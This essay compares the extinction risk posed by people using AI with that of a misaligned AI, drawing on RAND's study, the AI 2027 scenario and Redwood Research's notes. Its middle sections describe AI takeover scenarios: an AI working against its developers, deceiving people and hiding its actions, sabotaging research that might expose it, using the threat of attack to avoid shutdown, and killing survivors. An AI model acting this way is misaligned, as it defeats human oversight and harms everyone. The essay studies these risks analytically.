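# Could people armed with AI threaten survivors the way a misaligned AI might?

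## Why survivors matter in comparing AI with other threats

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Over the past two decades, a small academic field has developed to study possible causes, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Much of its work compares these threats, because governments and funders cannot attend to all of them at once. Many people in the field put AI first, and they mostly mean misaligned AI, which pursues ends its developers and operators did not want. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the literature, identifies loss of control as the AI scenario with the most direct link to extinction. In this scenario, people can no longer limit, redirect or stop what an AI system does.

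Death tolls alone would not produce that ranking. One estimate in the same survey puts the deaths from a nuclear war between Russia and the United States above five billion, mostly from crop failure and famine, though another group of modellers expects much milder effects. AI ranks higher when people also consider who would survive. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be a far greater moral tragedy than the deaths of even 99% of the people now alive, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that the odds of recovering from a collapse matter in practice to anyone who accepts this view.

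The case for ranking AI first on these grounds, the survivor asymmetry for short, runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe is existential only if humanity never recovers from it.
2. A few thousand survivors might be enough for recovery.
3. Nuclear wars and pandemics kill without regard to who is left, and then they fade.
4. A misaligned AI could observe who was left and act again.
5. So a misaligned AI is likelier than a war or a pandemic to turn a huge disaster into a permanent one.

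The conclusion is comparative. Someone can accept it and still think an AI takeover improbable.

In an interview reprinted in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), podcast host Rob Wiblin told the philosopher Toby Ord that to end humanity's control of its future, a threat has to arise, spread across the world and then overcome the people who are left. The last step is hard for a disease, he said, because some people live where it hardly ever arrives. An AI threat may be unlikely to arise, but the later steps are easier to picture because AI "has intent in a way that a disease doesn't". Ord agreed, but only "at some very high level".

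### Extinction and collapse

Premise 1 covers more than extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints. In extinction, every living human has died. In irreversible collapse, people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may even be prosperous, but they have no meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and no realistic way to regain it. They say extinction needs a separate argument, because people live scattered across very different places and even an unprecedented global disaster does not imply that all of them die. Anyone who predicts extinction, they say, has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would each fail.

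The line between a terrible collapse and an unrecoverable one is harder to draw. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he counts a collapse as existential if humanity, having lost civilisation, would be more likely to go extinct than to rebuild it. By collapse he means a return to the way people lived 15,000 years ago, and he finds it hard to see how nuclear war could cause that. He says people disagree enormously about the chance of recovery, with some putting it at 99.9% and others at about 10%. Civilisation arose independently more than five times, which supports the optimists, but Wiblin replied that the Industrial Revolution happened only once.

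### How few people would be enough

Conservation biologists call the smallest population that can be expected to persist the minimum viable population. Estimates for humans vary widely, largely because researchers are asking different questions. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* describes a simulation in which a Mars settlement needed only 22 people at the start, but success meant keeping a colony of at least ten going for 28 years. *Mars Colonization* estimates that an off-world colony that is supposed to last needs at least 5,000 people. The people who first settled Sahul, the ancient landmass that joined Australia to New Guinea, needed a founding group of about 1,300 or more to avoid dying out, according to *Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident*.

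Biologists argued through the 1980s and 1990s over how many individuals a species needs to avoid inbreeding and keep its ability to evolve. Their thresholds ranged from 500 to 5,000 before they settled between 500 and 1,000, according to *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*. These figures are for effective population size, a measure of how many individuals contribute genes to the next generation under idealised conditions, and the actual population usually has to be larger. In models of endangered species, minor changes to the inputs or structure can change the estimated minimum population more than the other results, according to *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis*.

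The spread matters less for the survivor asymmetry than one might expect, because even 5,000 people are fewer than one in a million of those alive today. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, treated anything under 5,000 survivors as extinction.

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000. She thinks the practical danger begins well above that, because failed harvests and natural shocks can wipe out small, scattered groups regardless of their genetic diversity. She considers extinction fairly unlikely if 800,000 people survive a war combined with a biological attack, but her best guess is that it becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

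A toy calculation of hers shows why. Suppose a disaster leaves eight million people in 800 groups of 10,000, and suppose each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99 multiplied by itself 800 times, or about 1 in 3,000. Pessimism about each group, however extreme, does not add up to pessimism about the species so long as there are many groups. (With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds the figure rises to 45%, but then one has to believe that a community the size of a small city would almost certainly vanish.)

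The arithmetic assumes, as Rodriguez acknowledges, that each group's fate is independent of the others'. A drought in one region does not harm people on another continent, but an enemy looking for survivors threatens every group. If such an enemy had, to use an invented figure, a one in ten chance of being able to destroy them all, the probability of extinction would be at least one in ten. Splitting the survivors into 8,000 groups instead of 800 would not lower it unless the split made the enemy's task harder. Her estimates also set aside any second catastrophe. That excludes follow-up attacks, meaning any deliberate action against survivors after a first strike, so the estimates do not simply carry over to a world where someone is willing to launch one.

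### What war and disease lack

The literature on nuclear war and pandemics mostly supports premise 3. Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that there is no scientifically known pathway from all-out nuclear war with current arsenals to human extinction, though he expects the arsenals to grow. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic alone to cause extinction. Experts disagree more about engineered pandemics. Some judge extinction from them extremely unlikely but don't rule it out, while Ord puts the probability far higher. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls extinction "a very high bar" even for several disasters at once.

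Unlike a virus, however, nuclear war is directed by people. Governments choose the targets, and commanders with weapons left could fire again. Survivors can hope to be left alone because the warring states want to defeat each other and have no reason to pursue farmers in a neutral country. The famine that follows is indiscriminate, but it ends. The asymmetry between AI and other threats therefore comes partly from what attackers want. Intelligence alone does not explain it, since the people who fight wars are intelligent too.

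Premise 4 combines two stories about AI. In one, the AI removes survivors on purpose because they might resist or build a rival. As Nate Soares asks in *But why would the AI kill us?*, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" In the other, survivors die without being pursued. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* grants that an AI in full control might ignore people in remote places, but argues that they would die anyway as a side effect of industrial expansion, which would cover the land with infrastructure and heat or cool the planet to suit machines. Neither story is certain. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that keeping humans alive might take only a minute share of such an AI's resources.

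Survival under an AI would not necessarily count as recovery either. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he does not claim AI is an extinction risk, because a system that had gone badly wrong might keep people around if they interested it. He would still call the result existential, since the AI would control humanity's future. AI also differs from the other threats in that survivors of a takeover would share the world with the AI, rather than having it to themselves as they would after a war or a plague.

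### Misuse, misalignment and omnicide

In misuse, unlike misalignment, a person decides on the harmful end and the AI serves it, and Sienicki and Sienicki observe that the system may be working exactly as intended. Official definitions blur this boundary a little. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "misalignment" for cases where an AI knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for a tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. If "society as a whole" is meant literally, an AI that loyally helped one man kill everybody would be misaligned. That makes some sense, but it erases the distinction between an AI with its own ends and an AI that carries out a murderer's. The narrower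 sense, tied to developers and operators, preserves that distinction.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI do what people want lower the risk of takeover but plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Their reason is that a person who wants to use a very powerful AI for a terrible purpose needs it to follow instructions reliably. They add that this tradeoff is avoidable in principle.

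They are mainly concerned with misuse in which someone seizes power and nobody else can resist. A dictator wants subjects, so this kind of misuse leaves survivors almost by design, though they might never escape the regime. Omnicidal actors, meaning people or groups who want all or nearly all humans dead, are much rarer. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, the biologist Kevin Esvelt also distinguished people who want to kill everyone from people who want only to bring civilisation down. He placed Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who sent mail bombs in a campaign against modern technology, in the second group. An attacker like that might do appalling damage but then have no reason to harm the survivors, provided they stayed poor and scattered.

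### People as the attacker

Premise 4 doesn't require the attacker to be a machine. Observing who is left and attacking again takes a purpose, information and the means to strike, and people have hunted down defeated enemies throughout history. Humanity as a whole has escaped this partly because almost nobody wants everyone dead, and partly because the few who might have wanted it lacked the skill, labour and persistence. Capable AI could supply some of what they lacked. If people use it to plan, design and follow up an attack, do they threaten survivors the way a misaligned AI might?

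The answer affects how experts draw up risk budgets, which are tables or models that split total existential risk among its sources, often to decide where money and effort go. Ord's table in *The Precipice* (2020) is a well-known example. A biological attack that people carry out with AI's help could be counted under pandemics or under AI. If survivors are endangered by a persistent and intelligent enemy, an attack with such an enemy behind it belongs closer to misaligned AI. Counting it under pandemics would then understate the danger, because it is easy to assume that anything in that category will behave like a disease, spreading and then fading with many people still alive.

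One question is how closely people armed with AI would resemble a misaligned AI in their extinction profile, the features of an attacker that determine whether anyone survives and recovers: aim, reach, endurance and the ability to act again. One reason to expect a difference is that human attackers grow old and need food and shelter in the same world they are wrecking. Another is that they could hardly kill survivors slowly through industrial expansion unless they commanded an AI capable of it, and in that case their attack would differ little from an AI takeover.

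Evidence on whether an attacker could succeed does not settle how likely anyone is to try. A researcher at RAND, the American policy institute, made the same distinction in Scientific American when describing a study that examined only whether AI could wipe out humanity, not whether it would try. For human attackers, there is at least historical evidence of intent. ÓhÉigeartaigh expects groups willing to bring about global catastrophe or extinction to be rare, but notes that some have come close to it in ideology. Ord agrees that very few people want to use catastrophic biological weapons, but he adds that as more people become able to, the chance grows that one of them will want to, and that language models speed this up. A small cult may want to pursue survivors across continents without having nearly the reach to do so, and a large state with that reach may have no wish to.

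## Survivors in published scenarios of AI takeover

Comparing human attackers with a misaligned AI requires a specific account of what the AI would do to survivors. Published takeover scenarios supply several, and they differ more than the survivor asymmetry might suggest. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most widely read. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, and the scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, and everyone dies in the one called "race".

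### Industry first, then the attack

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its most advanced AI, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

By the end of 2027 the successor could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could still switch it off, so it lobbies, gives excellent advice and waits. During 2028 it manages new industrial zones whose factories mostly build more factories, and by the end of the year they produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs strike a bargain, which they present to the public as a peace deal, and a joint system called Consensus-1 replaces them both and has no rival. It waits until mid-2030, when people are getting in the way of its expansion,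 to kill almost all of them with biological weapons. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as sailors on submarines and people in bunkers.

The biological attack comes at the very end of the story, when everyone already knows that the AIs could overpower them, so it is not how Consensus-1 takes control. By then the robot industry has spread across large parts of the ocean, and its drones can easily hunt down the few survivors, whom Consensus-1 no longer needs for anything.

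A published scenario is not evidence that an AI takeover will happen. AI 2027 describes its scenario as a best guess and compares predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. The order of events matters more than the dates when comparing the scenario with attacks by humans.

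### When millions survive

In a scenario by Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, the AI uses a biological weapon that kills all but 3% of humanity, and the survivors have no power at all, according to the essay *Extinction Attacks* (2026). Three per cent of today's population is about 240 million people, 300 times the 800,000 survivors at which Rodriguez considers extinction fairly unlikely. Most researchers would expect a group that size to recover if a disease had killed everyone else and then faded.

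*Extinction Attacks* explains why the number of survivors might not help them. The AI would attack to put humanity in a position from which it could never catch up, and killing half the population might be enough. In the essay's illustration, humanity is still slightly more powerful than the AI just after the attack, but the AI grows faster than humanity recovers and soon overtakes it. Estimates of the minimum viable population are no guide here because they don't account for such a rival.

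### An early gamble

A weaker AI might have to attack before it had an industry of its own. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy and has a plan for surviving biological attacks, told 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview that an AI might gamble on devastating humanity with biological weapons and then rebuilding. If the first attack did not kill everyone, he said, it might attack again later. He admitted that this sounded more like science fiction than his other worries, and credited the idea to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wiblin, his interviewer, added that because no disease can infect an AI, even the threat of an attack might help it bargain its way out of a shutdown, though he called this idea "a bit speculative".

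Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths offer some support for the idea. They suggest that less powerful AIs would be more likely to kill a large share of humanity, because they would be less confident of winning otherwise. An AI that had taken over without total dominance might also kill most people to protect its position.

The AI with the strongest reason to pursue survivors may therefore be the least able to do it. Consensus-1 can reach anybody but would lose little by leaving a few sailors alone. An AI that gambled on an early takeover would have strong reason to worry about survivors, but it might have few robots and might have just killed the people who kept its electricity running.

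### Pursuit, displacement and disempowerment

Survivors can fail to recover in three ways in this literature, and each makes different demands on the AI.

Pursuit means deliberately killing survivors after the first strike. The AI might want them dead only because they could resist. Pursuit does not always require an economy that runs without people. A short campaign could use machines, fuel and chips that people had made before the attack, while a long one would need replacements.

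An AI could kill people by displacing them, even if it had no wish to kill anyone. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* describes a superintelligence in control of the world as a technological civilisation in its own right, which would keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy. People would die because this growth had changed the planet around them. The scenario requires an AI economy that can run and expand without human labour, since it could not rely on the work of people it had killed.

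The speed of displacement depends on how fast such an economy could double. *AI 2027* says the human economy doubles about every 20 years and a fully robotic one might double in less than a year. After a decade, an economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger, while one that doubled every 20 years would have grown by about 40%. Living somewhere remote protects people from a virus that never reaches them, but it would only delay their displacement by an industry growing at the faster rate.

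In disempowerment scenarios, people survive but never regain control. This requires an AI that intends to stay in power, but not necessarily one that intends to kill. Clymer's survivors lose control after a massacre, but the AI might not have to attack at all. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said the most plausible takeover story is one in which people give the AIs everything they need. In that story, the AIs quietly sabotage research that might expose them, cures for diseases arrive, and people may believe indefinitely that everything turned out well. Since these people could keep working, the AI would not need an economy that ran without them, at least at first.

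Redwood Research's notes estimate that if misaligned AIs take over, the chance of human extinction is about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of that, the largest share. Killing during the takeover, or to hold on to power afterwards, adds a 5% chance in the cases where expansion has not already caused extinction. AIs that actively want people dead add about 4%. These figures are guesses, and the notes describe themselves as low-effort, but the figures imply that most of the extinction risk from a takeover does not involve anyone hunting survivors.

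The same notes estimate that keeping people alive during the expansion would probably delay it by less than a month and use under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually have. They give roughly 70% odds that an AI would have at least a slight motive to accept those losses and would act on it. But a commenter put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make displacement much more likely.

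A slight motive to spare people protects them only against displacement. An AI that spared people because doing so took almost no resources would have little reason to spare them if they threatened its hold on power. It might therefore kill survivors who tried to rebuild an advanced civilisation, even if it left quieter ones alone.

### The tournament's objection

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament strongly doubted that AI would cause human extinction. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes one participant, who wrote that perhaps the most common argument against it was that killing all but 5,000 people would be incredibly difficult.

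As part of the argument, several teams wrote that tracking down so many scattered people would take enormous resources and that people would be ingenious about staying alive. One team also expected the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other countries to fight back while the AI was still trying to gain control of mines and chip factories.

The rest of the argument was about motive. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes. It argued that these people could hardly threaten an AI, so the AI would have no reason to go after them. Another team compared them to raccoons and did not expect an AI to exterminate either, since both would pose little or no threat to it.

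The practical argument is persuasive if the AI attacks early. It is much weaker for Consensus-1, which has spare robots all over the world and has already won over the governments that might have fought it. The argument from motive is a reason to doubt that an AI would pursue remote people, but not that it would displace them, because it could build over their land without seeing them as a threat.

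The forecasts also disagree partly because the questions differed. The tournament's forecasts of extinction ran no later than 2100, while Redwood Research counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. Someone who expected displacement to be slow could consistently give a low probability on the tournament's question and a higher one on Redwood's. Disempowerment that left 240 million survivors, as in Clymer's scenario, would not have counted as extinction in the tournament, where the threshold was 5,000.

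The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the tournament, later organised a structured debate between people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The two groups began roughly 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe from AI. According to FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, they were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years, which covered extinction, major falls in population and very low wellbeing. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics mostly doubted that AI would cause a complete disaster, or a fast one, but they were not confident that it would turn out well for people.

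### Whether defenders have AI too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that only one side in the scenario has superhuman abilities. He argues that the biological attack would be far less certain to succeed if defenders had comparable AI. He wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own devices and is explicitly loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied in the discussion under *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that humanity never learns how to make such AI in the race ending.

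Consensus-1 faces no opponents with AI, but human attackers usually would. If a murderer's AI reliably does as he asks, somebody has worked out how to make AI obey people, so defenders can have obedient AI too. Their systems would probably be better than his if they have more money and computing power, though they might still respond too late or fail to protect people outside rich countries.

### What an attack could cost the AI

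*Extinction Attacks* gives several reasons why an AI might hold back from attacking. An attack takes many steps, and people might notice any of them. Longer preparation would make the attack more reliable but would also give people more time to discover it. If an attack intended to kill billions killed 100 million instead, and people worked out which AI was responsible, they would probably shut it down and delete every copy they could find, preventing a follow-up attack. If nobody traced the attack, the AI might still be worse off than before.

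Even a successful attack could destroy the AI. Nuclear strikes on all the world's cities would also destroy most of its data centres. A biological attack would leave the machines intact, but something would have to take over power generation within hours or days, and much of the AI's computing hardware would wear out within a few years. Replacing it would require mines, chip factories, shipping and power stations across many countries. The AI would need enough robots, or enough obedient people, to run all of this before the existing hardware failed. According to the essay, an AI that existed only as a chatbot and somehow killed everybody would gain only a few years of security.

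The essay suggests that such an AI might do better to negotiate, to hide and pursue its goals on a small scale, or to spend decades earning people's trust while they hand it more authority, but notes that it could still attack later. The AI's dependence on people is therefore a good reason for it not to attack early, but it doesn't give much reason to expect safety once robots can do the work, which is when Consensus-1 attacks. Even an AI that still needed people might attack, despite poor odds, if it expected its developers to replace it next month.

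While AI still depends on people, killing every human would eventually destroy the AI too, but killing most of them might not if it could make the rest work for it. Nobody knows when that dependence will end. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes as a milestone a population of AIs that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thinks this is plausible within five to ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee believes it might never happen. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, covers the shortcomings of today's humanoid robots and the role of tacit knowledge, meaning practical skills that people have never fully written down.

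### A checklist for any attacker

The scenarios suggest what to look for under each of the four features of the extinction profile. RAND's four requirements for human extinction overlap with these features, but this checklist is meant for human attackers as much as for AI.

1. Aim: does the attacker want everyone dead, or would it stop once people could no longer resist? Clymer's AI stops at 3%. The aim also has to outlast the first strike, because a follow-up attack needs an attacker that still wants one.
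2. Reach: can the attacker harm people in every inhabited region, including those with no military or economic value? Consensus-1 can do so directly with drones. An expanding AI industry could do it without aiming at anyone.
3. Endurance: can the attacker keep itself alive and supplied for as long as survivors hold out, in a world its own attack has damaged? An AI needs chips, power and labour. People need food, shelter and good health, and a campaign that lasted generations would need successors who shared the original aim.
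4. Ability to act again: if the first strike fails or leaves many people alive, does the attacker still have its freedom and the means for another? It would have to escape blame or be too strong to punish. The early gambler can't count on either.

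## RAND's study of what human extinction would require

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report from May 2025, starts with the physical obstacles to killing everyone rather than with a scenario that gives an AI whatever abilities the story needs. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon wrote it, and Vermeer also describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's initial hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would have refuted it. A collapse of society did not count if some people survived.

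RAND looked for such a scenario in three threats that people already worry about: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, including malicious geoengineering, a deliberate attempt to make the planet too hot to live on. The study is about AI, but most of the physical limits it describes apply to human attackers too, because a warhead does the same damage whether a general or an AI launches it.

### What each threat could do

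The authors were most confident about nuclear weapons. They considered three ways AI might bring about a nuclear war: a government might build AI into nuclear decision-making, AI might deceive the decision-makers, or AI might gain control without permission. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, they found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. Vermeer explains that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

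They were less sure about pathogens. Vermeer's article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but in the report the researchers could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, though they could not rule it out. An engineered outbreak might be far deadlier than any natural plague. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the attacker would have to reach each of them separately.

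RAND found that malicious geoengineering could cause extinction, unlike ordinary climate change, which people could survive by moving to cooler places, even to the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could leave no habitable place on Earth. RAND calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. The attackers would not need to pursue survivors, because the heat would reach everywhere. But they would have to produce chemicals on roughly the scale of the world's plastics industry and hide this from international monitoring, which is far beyond the means of a small group.

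The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A pandemic scenario that the authors cannot rule out does not refute it, and a geoengineering scenario in which AI has no clear role may not either. The results are less reassuring about whether extinction is possible, since the authors left that possibility open for two of the three threats. They also examined the threats mostly one at a time, although they acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine them. They add that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, even if it was large enough to recover in normal conditions.

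Most of Vermeer's recommendations would help against human attackers as well as AI. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. He also supports AI safety research but opposes shutting down AI development over such an uncertain risk, because people value the benefits they expect from AI.

### The survivor arithmetic

If a disease infected everyone on Earth and killed 99.99% of them, more than 800,000 people would still be alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population, a number consistent with most estimates of the minimum viable population.

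Each additional nine in the death rate divides the number of survivors by ten, so 99.999% leaves about 80,000 people and 99.9999% leaves about 8,000. The forecasting tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. To get there from 800,000, an attacker would have to kill more than 99% of the people who had survived the initial disaster.

This arithmetic favors the attacker because it assumes that everyone catches the disease. If just 1% of humanity never caught it, about 80 million people would survive even if it killed everyone it infected. Once a disease is deadly enough, the number of survivors depends much less on how deadly it is than on how many people it never reaches. That is why the RAND study emphasizes isolated communities and argues that extinction would require follow-up attacks.

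Isolation could also harm the survivors it protects. One of the main uncertainties in Rodriguez's estimates is whether surviving groups would avoid one another, perhaps for fear of infection, until some became too small to last. She thinks this is fairly unlikely to cause extinction, but she assumes that nobody is hunting the survivors. Survivors who knew they were being hunted would have another reason to distrust strangers, and scattered groups might take longer to join up and rebuild.

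### Four requirements, three attackers

RAND's study concludes that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. First, it would need extinction as its objective. Second, it would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. Third, it would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hide its actions long enough to succeed. Fourth, it would have to keep operating without human maintainers after society began to collapse, because killing the last survivors would take further action.

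These are requirements for an AI, but RAND also claims more broadly that extinction is implausible in all three cases unless "an actor" intends it. That actor could be a person. RAND considers it plausible that various human actors could one day attack with a novel pathogen, though that is far short of killing everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against using the conditions for an autonomous AI catastrophe as a universal checklist, since people can do severe harm with AI that has very little autonomy. The table therefore adapts RAND's requirements to each kind of attacker.

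| Requirement | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extinction objective | Present from the start, in the very few who want it | Present from the start, if the AI goes along with it | The AI must somehow acquire it |
| Control of key physical systems | Some states have part of it; small groups have little | AI may add skill, but people still need equipment and access | Needs robots, connected machinery or human helpers |
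| Human help and concealment | The group does its own work, but each recruit might inform on it | Fewer recruits, but the AI's developer might notice | Must persuade or deceive people until robots can replace them |
| Continuing after society collapses | Weak: needs food, medicine, fuel and eventually successors | Weak: the people and the AI both need supplies | Not possible today; strong if AI becomes self-sufficient |

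Of the four capabilities, the objective of causing extinction is the one where people most clearly have an advantage over AI. We already know that some people want to kill others, but anyone predicting that an AI will cause extinction has to explain where its goal came from. Vermeer thinks someone might create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, but that is a claim about future systems.

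Physical control is harder for both human attackers and a misaligned AI. People can handle equipment themselves, and later trials measure how much AI adds to what they can do in a laboratory. An AI without a body needs people to act for it or machines it can operate. Another RAND paper raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Hijacked robots would be as useful to a human attacker as to a misaligned AI, though the paper suggests existing security practices could limit the danger if people apply them properly.

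AI may help attackers most with secrecy. A conspiracy that needs fifty specialists has fifty people who might go to the police, and an AI that could do the work of forty would remove most of that risk. The attackers could also make up for the AI's weaknesses. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems cannot cause loss of control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. A person could do some of the planning and hiding for the AI and give it access to systems it could not reach alone. So an AI too limited to take over might still be useful to someone planning an attack.

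### Outlasting the collapse

People seem least able to meet the last requirement. If a small group released something that killed most of humanity, and its members were somehow unharmed, they would live in a world without working hospitals, fuel deliveries or factories, and they could not replace most of what broke. They would have to feed themselves, stay healthy and stay loyal to one another while trying to reach millions of survivors on every continent.

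Today's AI would do no better because, according to RAND's study, the infrastructure it depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once a pandemic had killed enough people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of differing opinions about AI risk, includes a similar sceptical argument that superintelligence will arrive before AI can sustain itself, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would stop working and some people would survive.

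AI could become self-sufficient, however, while people will always need to eat. In a debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra gives better than even odds of self-sufficient AI within ten years. Lee gives less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty. He notes that sidewalk delivery robots seemed to work well six years ago and are still not everywhere. He expects humanoid robots to spread slowly too, because they have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair.

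Attackers who relied on a commercial AI system running in a distant data centre would probably lose it soon after the power failed, just when a follow-up attack would have to begin. If they ran a model on their own equipment, they would have to keep that equipment working as well as keep themselves alive. AI might make them far more capable in the weeks before the collapse but be of very little use to them in the years afterwards.

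The partnership may make more sense for the AI, because loyal people could do the physical work that robots cannot. Cotra suggests, as a weaker milestone, an AI population that a thousand unskilled people keep running by following instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks it would take far more people, probably tens of millions, because mines, forests and telephone lines all need workers on site. A large cult could supply a thousand workers, but if Lee is right, no cult could supply enough, and the attackers would have to spare and control as many people as live in a large country, which is hard to reconcile with wanting everyone dead. Both estimates are for a lasting AI economy, though, and a short campaign with existing machines would need fewer people.

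Some human attackers might not plan to survive. AI Impacts argues that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI that still needed people, but acknowledges that murder-suicide exists among humans. The prospect of starving after society collapses would not deter people who are ready to die, so dependence on society may restrain them less than it restrains an AI. It still limits what they can do, because attackers who die in the first strike cannot launch a second unless they leave behind an AI agent that continues without them. A willingness to die therefore makes a terrible first attack more likely, but does not make that attack much more likely to end in extinction.

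### The reply that control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, published a reply soon after RAND's study came out. It objected that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three threats that people already know about. Its main objection was that RAND asked how an attacker could kill everyone directly, although anyone who seizes power by force rarely needs to do that. The Observatory argued that attackers can take control by showing enough strength and destroying enough of their opponents' ability to resist. They can then kill whomever they like, by any means and as slowly as they like.

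The group's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. The Netherlands surrendered because further resistance seemed pointless. The group argues that an AI might need even less violence, because it could spread persuasive stories or steal money to hire people, and that it would not need to hurry once it had control.

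RAND's requirements are easier to meet for an attacker who already controls society. The attacker doesn't have to work in secret or outlast a collapse, because power stations and farms can keep running until the attacker no longer needs them. According to RAND, nobody could carry out lethal geoengineering by accident, partly because the attacker would have to hide the work from human observers. An AI in control of the planet would not have to hide it. As in the disempowerment scenarios, it could also keep people working until it no longer needed them.

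The study and the reply are partly about different questions. RAND deliberately confined itself to extinction, while the Observatory treats loss of control as the disaster that matters most, whether or not extinction follows. Someone could accept all of RAND's findings about warheads and pathogens and still agree with the Observatory that an AI takeover would be existential. The reply is less convincing as evidence that such a takeover is likely, because it shows that conquest can take much less killing than extinction, but not that an AI could conquer the world.

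The Observatory says its argument applies to bad actors as well as to misaligned AI, since an AI capable of taking control would be dangerous in either case. The argument is weak for a small group of attackers. They would no longer have to survive in the ruins, but they would have to take over the world first, and a cult that cannot chase survivors across continents could not govern those continents either. A large state, or a leader whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's, would have a better chance. Such a ruler could get food, fuel and soldiers from a working economy.

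Ageing is harder to solve. A misaligned AI could wait a century for its robots to improve, if it kept copying itself and its goals did not change. A person who took power at 50 might have 30 or 40 years, after which the plan would depend on heirs, who might well prefer ruling people to killing them. The ruler could entrust the task to an AI that would never abandon it, but then the plan would outlast the ruler only because of the AI, and its later stages would look much like an attack by a misaligned AI.

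Rotterdam is also a poor precedent for a conqueror who wants everyone dead. The Dutch surrendered because they expected most people to live if they did, and people who knew that the conqueror meant to kill them all would have much less reason to give in. He could hide his intentions, but he would eventually need soldiers and officials to carry them out, and he would mean to kill them too. Unless machines could do their work, he would need their cooperation until the end. The occupation of the Netherlands lasted only five years, because the Allied powers were outside German control and fought back. A human attacker who followed the Observatory's route would need to control every country that might fight back, for as long as the killing took.

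## Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet biological weapons programme

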